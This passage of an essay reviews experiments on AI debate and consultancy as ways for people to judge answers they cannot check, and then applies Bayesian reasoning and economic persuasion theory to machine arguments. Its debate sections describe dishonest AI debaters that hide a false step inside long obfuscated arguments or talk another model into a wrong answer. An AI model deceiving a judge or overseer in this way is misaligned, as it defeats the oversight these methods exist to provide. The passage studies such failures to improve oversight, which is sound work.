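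If the two arguments made no difference when the model was right, the 4-point difference in overall accuracy implies a gain of about 16 points on the questions it got wrong, which were a quarter of the total. Losing a little over 5 points on the other three-quarters would have cancelled that gain. The more often a model is right, the smaller the loss on its right answers that would cancel the same gain on its wrong ones. If the model were right 95% of the time, a loss of less than 1 point would be enough.

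People gave the right answer in 72 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation, so those successes had little to do with judging arguments.

In a second study, 106 people spent up to 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online after seeing a model's answer. Half of them also received a list, written by the model, of points to check. People with the list were 73% accurate, and those without it were 74% accurate. When the model was wrong, experts often thought that fewer than half of the points on its list would help someone find the right answer. A debater who wants to win has more reason to point out the weakest step first.

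### Debates about disputed facts

Two further experiments recorded people's answers before and after a debate, so they show which answers changed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judged claims about it, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued one side or both over three rounds, citing sources that the participants couldn't see.

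Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people questions about unfamiliar technology. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides for 92 people and a single side for another 80. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or funded research into them and then gave up because they weren't viable. In the debate, one side pointed out that Concorde had carried paying passengers, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

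The table shows the share of all answers that changed in each direction. The figures for Rahman and colleagues combine their results for the two groups.

| Experiment | Set-up | Accuracy before and after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% → 70.1% | 16.5% | 9.6% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% → 60.0% | 17.6% | 19.0% |
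| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% → 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% → 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

In both experiments, a single persuader corrected about as many wrong answers as a debate did, but changed two to five times as many right answers to wrong ones. The opponent in a debate seems to help mainly by giving people reasons to keep the answers they already had right. This fits the experiments with one persuader, in which a fluent argument often overturned a right answer that the person couldn't justify.

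In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, consultants were more persuasive when they argued for the truth. A consultant who disagreed with someone persuaded 75% of the people who were wrong and 51% of those who were right. People's accuracy still fell slightly, because more of them started out right than wrong.

Debate beat consultancy by 15 points among people with mainstream views but by only 5 among sceptics, and the smaller difference could be due to chance. Mainstream participants' accuracy fell from 63% to 56% after consultancy. The evidence that the two groups really responded differently is weak (p = 0.13), so it would be premature to conclude that mainstream participants trusted the machine too much.

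Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, average confidence rose from 57% to 73% after consultancy and from 58% to 68% after debate.

### Starting below chance

The 16-point gain reported by Carro and colleagues may exaggerate the effect of debate, because the people in that group started at 41.3%, worse than guessing. To see whether people would change their minds in both directions, the researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to hold a false general belief, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Someone with such a belief tends to choose the wrong specific answer too, so low starting scores were likely.

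But this doesn't explain why the debate group started 10 points lower than the consultancy group. Among people with a false general belief, 20% of the debate group and 37.5% of the consultancy group chose the right specific answer before hearing any arguments. By chance, the debate group may have started with more errors to correct.

When unsure people answer a two-choice question again, their accuracy also tends to drift towards 50%, whatever they read in between. No group answered twice without hearing an argument, so the experiment can't measure this drift. But drift can't be the whole explanation, because if people had guessed again, about half of the 38 who were right at first would have switched to the wrong answer, and only 4 did. Of the 54 who were wrong at first, 19 switched to the right answer. At those rates, a group that started at 51.3%, like the consultancy group, would have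 gained about 12 points.

Two other groups in the same study provide a better check because both started close to 50%. They read the same kind of debate, then discussed the question with other people or with language models. After reading but before any discussion, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. The average gain was about 8 points, though neither result is clearly distinguishable from chance after correcting for the number of tests. The low start may therefore account for as much as half of the 16 points.

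Discussion after that did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in the group that talked to other people, while average confidence rose by about 5 points. Groups do much better on the selection task, where a member who has the answer can show the others why it is right. That isn't possible in a chat with strangers when the question is about American aviation policy in the 1970s.

### Does the exchange itself matter?

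In a debate, unlike in consultancy, the judge hears both sides and the sides respond to each other. Experiments that separate the effects of these two differences have mostly used language models as judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared debates with pairs of separate arguments, in which neither persuader answers the other.

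| What the model judge saw | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| One persuader | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| A separate argument for each answer | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| A debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement on easy questions came from seeing both sides. On hard questions, the exchange added a further 3.7 points.

Elasky and colleagues tested a model judge on programming problems and logic puzzles where it could see everything. One model proposed an answer, and a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model combinations. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference.

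These results may not carry over to people. When Carro and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, without giving it any false beliefs, its accuracy fell from 85% to 79% after debates. The model already answered most questions correctly, so debates could do little except lead it to wrong answers. The same could be true of a person who knows the subject well.

### Arguments too long to refute

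Splitting a dispute in half works only if the opponent knows which half contains the error. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people in 2020, largely on counterintuitive physics questions, and found a way for this to fail that they call the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater gives a long argument in which every step looks plausible. The opponent knows that the conclusion is false and that some step must therefore be wrong, but can't say which.

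Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a 300-digit number is prime. Quick tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing what divides it, and the truthful debater has run one. The liar says that the number is prime, so nothing in the range of possible factors divides it. When the truthful debater asks about each half of the range, the liar says that neither contains a factor. At least one of these statements is false, but the truthful debater can only guess which. If there is a single factor in the range, the chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is about one in a thousand, and narrowing the range to a single number would take hundreds of guesses.

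The liar seems to the judge to survive every challenge. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the liar may not know where the factor is and so has nothing to hide. The opponent could explain the quick test instead, but then the judge has an argument for each side and can't see a flaw in either.

A judge therefore can't treat a failure to refute an argument as evidence that it is sound. Ignoring all long arguments wouldn't solve this, because some true answers need a long argument to support them.

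Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater who shows that the question is too hard to settle in the time available. The judge then ends up with no answer instead of a wrong one.
- Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, design rules under which the truthful side can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a liar with vastly more. The original theory had assumed that the truthful side could do an enormous amount of computation too.
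- The same three researchers proposed prover–estimator debate in 2025. One debater breaks a claim into steps, and the other estimates how likely each step is to be true, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. If it gives each of 100 steps a 98% chance, and errors in the steps are unrelated, the chance that they are all true is only 13%.

The last two remedies are mathematical results about idealised debaters and judges. Michael and colleagues leave the question of how often obfuscation is a problem in practice to future debates on harder questions. Obfuscation should be rare on a short puzzle like the canoe one, because the whole argument has only a few steps.

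### Letting the machines settle it

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models that have given different answers try to agree instead of competing. They look for the point on which their disagreement depends, and after each exchange either model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. A judge then sees the conversation and decides. All the judges were language models, so the work provides no direct evidence about people.

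The researchers used 620 expert-level questions on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. The table shows averages across two pairs of models and two weaker models that acted as judges.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| A separate argument for each answer | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the answer of the more accurate model in the pair | 64.6% |

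Debate did about as well as choosing between the two answers at random. Disagreement resolution did much better, but slightly worse than always following the more accurate model. A judge wouldn't necessarily know in advance which model that was. When Jiang and colleagues used more capable judges, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution.

The judges contributed almost nothing to the result. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and in the cases the researchers checked, the judges accepted the agreed answer more than 99% of the time. Because they accepted wrong answers as well as right ones, their accuracy almost exactly matched how often the models agreed on the right answer.

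Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honestly trying to find the answer. In a debate, a model that lies faces an opponent that gains by exposing the lie. In disagreement resolution, a persuasive liar could win over the other model, leaving the judge to hear only one side.

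## How far should an argument you cannot check change your mind?

An argument you can't check should change your mind only to the extent that you would be less likely to hear such a convincing one if its conclusion were false. If a machine can argue equally well for either answer to a question, finding its argument for one answer convincing is no evidence that the answer is right.

### The likelihood-ratio rule

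Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, makes this exact. Let w be the chance that a machine's argument convinces you when its answer is true, and v the chance that it convinces you when its answer is false. Then, once an argument has convinced you,

odds after = odds before × w / v

The fraction w / v is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose you start undecided between two answers, and a coin toss decides which one the machine argues for.

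| w | v | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the machine's answer is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 50% |
| 80% | 40% | 2 | 67% |
| 80% | 8% | 10 | 91% |

An argument that fails to convince you is also evidence. In the second row, the machine fails to convince you 20% of the time when its answer is true and 60% of the time when it is false, so an unconvincing argument should lower the probability that the answer is true from 50% to 25%. You would be convinced in 60% of cases and unconvinced in 40%, so your average probability afterwards would still be 50% (0.6 × 67% + 0.4 × 25%). Before an argument starts, you therefore can't expect it to move you towards its conclusion on average. Someone whose belief rises every time a machine argues is giving its arguments too much weight.

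The rule also implies that a machine that is good at arguing for anything should change your mind less. In the consultancy example in the previous section, making the consultant more persuasive raises w from 90% to 98% and v from 40% to 70%. The likelihood ratio falls from 2.25 to 1.4, so an undecided listener who finds the argument convincing should be 58% confident instead of 69%.

The persuasion rates that Jones and colleagues estimated imply a ratio of only about 1.01 for people who were unsure of their answer. If you knew only that you were one of these people and that the model had persuaded you, you would have had almost no reason to move from 50%. This ratio is an average over many people and questions, and it may be much higher for someone who knows the subject.

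A convincing argument should change your answer, not just your confidence in it, only if the ratio is greater than the odds you give that answer. The ratio must be above 2.3 if you are 70% confident and above 9 if you are 90% confident.

### When the persuader picks the facts

In *The Bottom Line*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a "clever arguer" hired by the owner of one of two boxes to persuade you that it contains a diamond. He argues that the arguer's conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, replies that it is often hard to argue convincingly for a falsehood, so a convincing argument is some evidence that its conclusion is true. In terms of the rule, v is usually lower than w. But this reply gets weaker as machines get better at defending falsehoods.

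Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, considers an arguer who may say only true things but can choose which. To convince you that a box contains a diamond, the arguer points out that it has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have that stamp. If you have to accept each true fact as evidence, it seems that the arguer can make you believe anything.

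Yudkowsky argues that you should consider the speaker's choice to tell you something as well as what they tell you. Suppose a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side two-thirds of the time. Someone flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. What you should conclude depends on the speaker's rule for choosing which flips to report. Yudkowsky gives three possible rules, and the table adds one that a persuader might use.

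| The speaker's rule | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Report flips 4, 6 and 9, whatever they are | 89% |
| Report every head | 6% |
| Report any three heads, if there are at least three | 59% |
| Report these flips only if all ten make a bias towards heads more than 98% likely | More than 98% |

A head is twice as likely from a coin that favours heads as from one that favours tails, so three heads from flips chosen in advance give odds of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds become 1 to 16. The persuader in the third row can find three heads 99.7% of the time if the coin favours heads, but also 70% of the time if it favours tails, so the odds are only 1.4 to 1.

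The same true sentence can justify anything from near-certainty to strong disbelief, depending on how the speaker chose it. People rarely know how a language model chooses what to say. They learn little from its list of 25 facts in favour of a policy unless they know how many it could have listed against it.

Yudkowsky also warns against using this reasoning to dismiss any argument you dislike. If you already know a subject well, a hostile speaker choosing facts selectively is no reason to assume your side has more evidence than you know of, and the facts still count. The risk of being misled is greatest when you are new to a subject and hear only one side.

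The example assumes that the arguer can't lie. If you can't see the box, and the arguer would mention a blue stamp whether or not the box had one, you learn nothing from hearing about the stamp. The facts of a reasoning item are usually visible, but a listener who can't follow the steps is in much the same position, because they can't check a claim such as "the rock pushes aside more water in the canoe."

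### Does the source still matter?

Yudkowsky has also argued that an expert's opinion adds very little once you have the expert's whole argument and can judge it. The opinion is evidence because experts respond to arguments, and true claims tend to have better arguments. Similarly, if a sprinkler runs only at night, the time of day helps you guess whether the pavement is wet, but it stops helping once you can see whether the sprinkler is on.

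Yudkowsky limits this to listeners who can understand the argument. He adds that authority always matters somewhat, because an expert is more likely to know of counter-evidence. When you can't check the steps, you can observe only how convincing the argument seems, so the source matters a great deal.

When a machine picks its own answer, its choice is evidence. If it gets a share r of two-choice questions like this one right, its choice has a likelihood ratio of r / (1 − r), or 9 when r is 90%. You can multiply this by the likelihood ratio for its argument if how convincing the argument seems depends only on whether the answer is true. The table shows how confident an undecided listener should then be.

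| Likelihood ratio of the argument | Coin toss picks the side | Machine picks the side and is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (you can't check it at all) | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 67% | 95% |
| 100 (you can check it well) | 99% | 99.9% |

The source makes a difference of 40 points when you can't judge the argument and less than 1 point when you can judge it well. In the top row, where you can't judge it, the machine's answer warrants exactly as much weight as it would with no reasons attached. If a fluent explanation makes you more confident than that, it has misled you, even if the answer is right.

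### A rational judge who convicts too many

In the cases discussed so far, persuasion goes wrong only when listeners give arguments too much weight. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that even listeners who make no mistake can be persuaded more often than the persuader is right.

In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both errors equally bad. She therefore convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely, on the assumption that a tie goes to the prosecutor. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but must report the full result honestly.

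The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of innocent ones. Here is what happens to 100 defendants:

| Investigation | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| One that reveals the whole truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's best choice | 30 | 30 | 70 |

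The investigation always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent, so a result that points to guilt has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. That moves the judge's odds of guilt from 3 to 7 to even, just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

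The judge is being reasonable, because half of the 60 people she convicts are guilty, and acquitting all of them would produce just as many errors. But the investigation has raised the conviction rate from 0% to 60% without making her verdicts any more accurate. The persuasion rate alone can't show how much a listener has learned. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) considers a prosecutor who knows only that a court convicts 40% of defendants. If the court follows the same rule as this judge, as few as 20% of defendants might be guilty.

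A stricter judge limits the damage. If she convicts only when guilt is at least 90% likely, the prosecutor can win at most 33 convictions per 100 defendants, about 3 of them wrongful. Robertson finds that the prosecutor still gains when the judge is extremely averse to loss, as long as the prosecutor doesn't underestimate how averse she is.

The judge gains nothing, but she doesn't lose anything either. A rational listener can't become less accurate on average by hearing an argument, because they could always ignore it. When arbitrary arguments make people less accurate, as DeepSeek's apparently did in the quiz by Liu and colleagues, people must be misjudging the arguments or their source.

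The judge can protect herself only because she knows how the investigation works. Kamenica (2019) describes the listeners in this theory as understanding how their information is produced. The economist Karthik Tadepalli, in an essay also called *Bayesian Persuasion*, applies the theory to persuasive AI. The cases are similar in that training settles how an AI model will argue before anyone asks it a question. But its users don't know how often it would have argued just as well for a falsehood.

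The prosecutor's power to persuade also depends on whether the judge believes the report. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies reports that give the official result with some probability and otherwise contain whatever the persuader wants. If the prosecutor had more than a three-in-seven chance (about 43%) of being able to replace the result with "guilty", even an investigation designed to reveal the whole truth would never persuade the judge to convict, because too many innocent people would also be reported guilty. By the same reasoning, people who can't check a machine's claims shouldn't let them change their minds if they know it lies freely.

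### When scepticism draws the truth out

A rational listener can sometimes get the whole truth from someone who would prefer to hide it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller who knows how many apples are in a closed box that can hold 100. The seller can say nothing or be vague, but can't lie.

If the seller says "at least six", a sceptical buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so even one with a poor product does best by revealing the number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can report or conceal many facts, provided the buyer can tell when something is missing.

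The two theories reach different results because they make different assumptions:

| | Prosecutor | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| What the persuader knows at first | No more than the listener | The truth |
| What the persuader chooses | What to investigate | Which facts to reveal |
| Can the persuader hide a result? | No | Yes, but the listener will notice |
| Can the persuader lie? | No | No |
| What the listener learns | Only what the investigation reveals | Everything relevant |

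When a seller leaves out a fact, a sceptical buyer can treat the omission as an admission, because the buyer knows that the seller has the answer. A judge can't treat a fact missing from the prosecutor's case that way, because the prosecutor never finds out for certain who is guilty.

A language model can lie, which neither theory allows. Even when it is honest, the listener may be unable to check what it says. Grossman gives the example of a doctor whose contribution to ulcer research would take years of medical training to explain. The doctor could say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" instead, but a patient can't easily check that.

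Listeners also have limited attention. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a fixed number of facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. A listener should treat the persuader who reports any three heads the same way. This assumption protects the buyer from being fooled on average, but the buyer no longer learns the whole truth.

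The hardest assumption to meet is that you would notice what an argument leaves out. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) finds that a firm is less likely to disclose a product's drawbacks when more of its customers are unaware that such drawbacks might exist. Similarly, if you have never thought about the canoe rising, you can't be suspicious when an argument for "up" doesn't mention it.

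Some of the result still holds when the listener doesn't know what the persuader has looked into. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models a persuader who investigates in secret and has a limited ability to misreport. The listener is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the persuader found. For a chatbot, the least secure assumption is the limit on misreporting, which depends on how its developers trained it and on whether anyone checks its claims.

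### Refusing to be argued into things

Sceptical buyers still listen to arguments, but the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, reposted in 2019), defends people who don't. He describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox ancient history and finding it obviously correct, then finding the rebuttals obviously correct, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on.

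This ended when Alexander read other unorthodox historians. Each seemed to have an overwhelming case, but their theories contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. He concluded that his sense of being convinced was worthless in ancient history, and decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the right response is to keep your original belief.

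The contradictory theories give a way to measure v. If five incompatible theories each convince you, at least four of the convincing arguments were for false theories. You could test yourself similarly by asking a machine to argue for "up" in one conversation and "down" in another. If you find both arguments convincing, neither should move you much. The test is imperfect because the machine may make its best case for only one side.

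Alexander applies this policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. But he thinks most people are right to use it widely, because a skilled talker could otherwise convince them of anything. He compares them to doctors who ignore an exciting new study until many others have confirmed it. Refusing to be persuaded does little harm when no available argument would be strong enough to justify changing your answer.

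Refusing every argument also means refusing the true ones. In the second row of the first table, where w is 80% and v is 40%, an undecided person who accepts convincing arguments and rejects the others will be right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who ignores them all. Ignoring arguments sacrifices much more accuracy on puzzles that people can check, such as those used by Trouche, Sander and Mercier, because false arguments rarely convince people there.

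Alexander accepts that refusing to be persuaded can leave people with false beliefs. People protect themselves by rejecting whatever sounds weird, so someone who grew up among believers in astrology may reject the claim that astrology doesn't work. He adds that people who take arguments seriously are more likely to adopt terrible ideas, but only they can discover that something everyone believes is wrong.

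A separate objection is that ignoring an argument doesn't justify ignoring its source. If a machine chose its own answer and is right 90% of the time on similar questions, someone with no view should be 90% confident in that answer, even if they find its reasons worthless. Alexander treats the archaeologists the same way. His policy therefore works best as advice about which sources to trust, and as a reason to refuse arguments from people or machines assigned a side to argue.

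### Argument as an asymmetric weapon

Alexander is more hopeful about argument in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017). He calls violence, rhetoric and documentaries symmetric weapons because they work equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong. If both sides use them, the right side wins only by luck. He calls logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it helps people who are right more than people who are wrong.

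Under the rule, a weapon is symmetric when w equals v. Even a small asymmetry would matter over enough independent arguments. If each had a likelihood ratio of 1.1, about 24 of them would move an undecided person to odds of 10 to 1. But arguments from the same model may not be independent, because the same mistake may appear in all of them, and in the answers the model gives to a thousand different people.

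Alexander claims this advantage for debate only under ideal conditions. At a minimum, both people have to want the conversation, respect each other, stay on the subject and be open to changing their minds. A machine instructed never to concede fails the last condition. The difference between the two essays is therefore smaller than it looks. Argument gives the truth an advantage when listeners can tell good steps from bad ones, which Alexander couldn't do with ancient history.

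The asymmetry can also favor false conclusions, as Alexander has since suggested. Tukanoan communities in the Colombian Amazon process bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, over several days. Someone who proposed skipping the last two days could point out that this saved time and that nobody fell ill that evening. A defender of the custom who knew no chemistry could say only that people had always done it. Here v is higher than w, so a convincing argument should make a listener *less* confident in its conclusion. But the listener would need to know beforehand that the question was of this kind.

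### Deferring and thinking for yourself

Philosophers have long disagreed about when to believe something on another person's word. David Hume argued in 1748 that we should trust reports because experience shows that they usually match the facts, and only to the extent that it does. The best reason for this view is that anyone who trusts without such evidence has no defence against a liar.

Thomas Reid argued in 1764 that people may trust others by default, because humans naturally tend to tell the truth and children have to believe a great deal before they can check anything. C. A. J. Coady strengthened this argument in 1992 by pointing out that most of the experience Hume relies on comes from other people's reports. Hardly anyone has personally checked enough reports to establish that testimony is reliable.

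Both views give you reason to distrust a machine that has been assigned a side, because it argues for that side whether or not it is true. They differ about an ordinary chatbot. On Hume's view, you need a record of its accuracy on similar questions. Reid's default might not extend to a chatbot, because he based it on human nature. Coady's point still partly applies, since most people who know a chatbot's record learned it from somebody else.

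Another dispute concerns *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how well you are reasoning. David Christensen imagines someone who solves a logic puzzle and then learns that they have taken a drug that makes most people get such puzzles wrong. Christensen argues that they should become less confident even if their reasoning was perfect. They can't rule out the drug's effects by relying on reasoning it may have damaged.

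Thomas Kelly replies that the original evidence must still count for something. It would be strange if the same warning made two people's beliefs equally reasonable when one had reasoned correctly and the other had made a mistake.

Knowing how often false arguments persuade people is a similar warning. On Christensen's view, it should make you doubt your feeling that the argument for "down" is sound. On Kelly's view, if you really have followed the point about weight and volume, you still have a good reason to believe it. But it is hard to tell from the inside whether you have followed it or only feel that you have. One test is to apply the argument to a new case. If you can work out that the pool's level would stay the same with a floating block of wood in place of the rock, you have probably understood the principle.

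Immanuel Kant gave the classic defence of intellectual autonomy in 1784, urging people to use their own understanding instead of deferring to a book, a pastor or a doctor. The strongest argument for this is that when you defer, you get an answer but can't explain it, apply it elsewhere or notice when it is wrong. If everyone defers to the same source, nobody is left to correct its mistakes.

John Hardwig argued in 1985 that it is sometimes more rational not to think for yourself. He described a physics paper with 99 authors, who had to rely on one another because no single person could have done all the work. Linda Zagzebski went further in 2012, arguing that the judgement of a suitable authority should replace your own reasons instead of being added to them. If you are right 70% of the time and your adviser is right 90% of the time, you will probably be wrong each time you overrule the adviser.

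A perfectly calibrated person could do better by overruling the adviser only when they had unusually strong reasons. But people often feel certain when they are wrong, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, and this gives some support to Zagzebski's stricter rule.

Jennifer Lackey objects that someone who has set their own reasons aside can't recognise when an authority says something outrageous. A machine that is right 90% of the time might still give an outrageous answer, such as that the sourdough jar was half full on day 5, and someone who defers to it completely would accept that answer.
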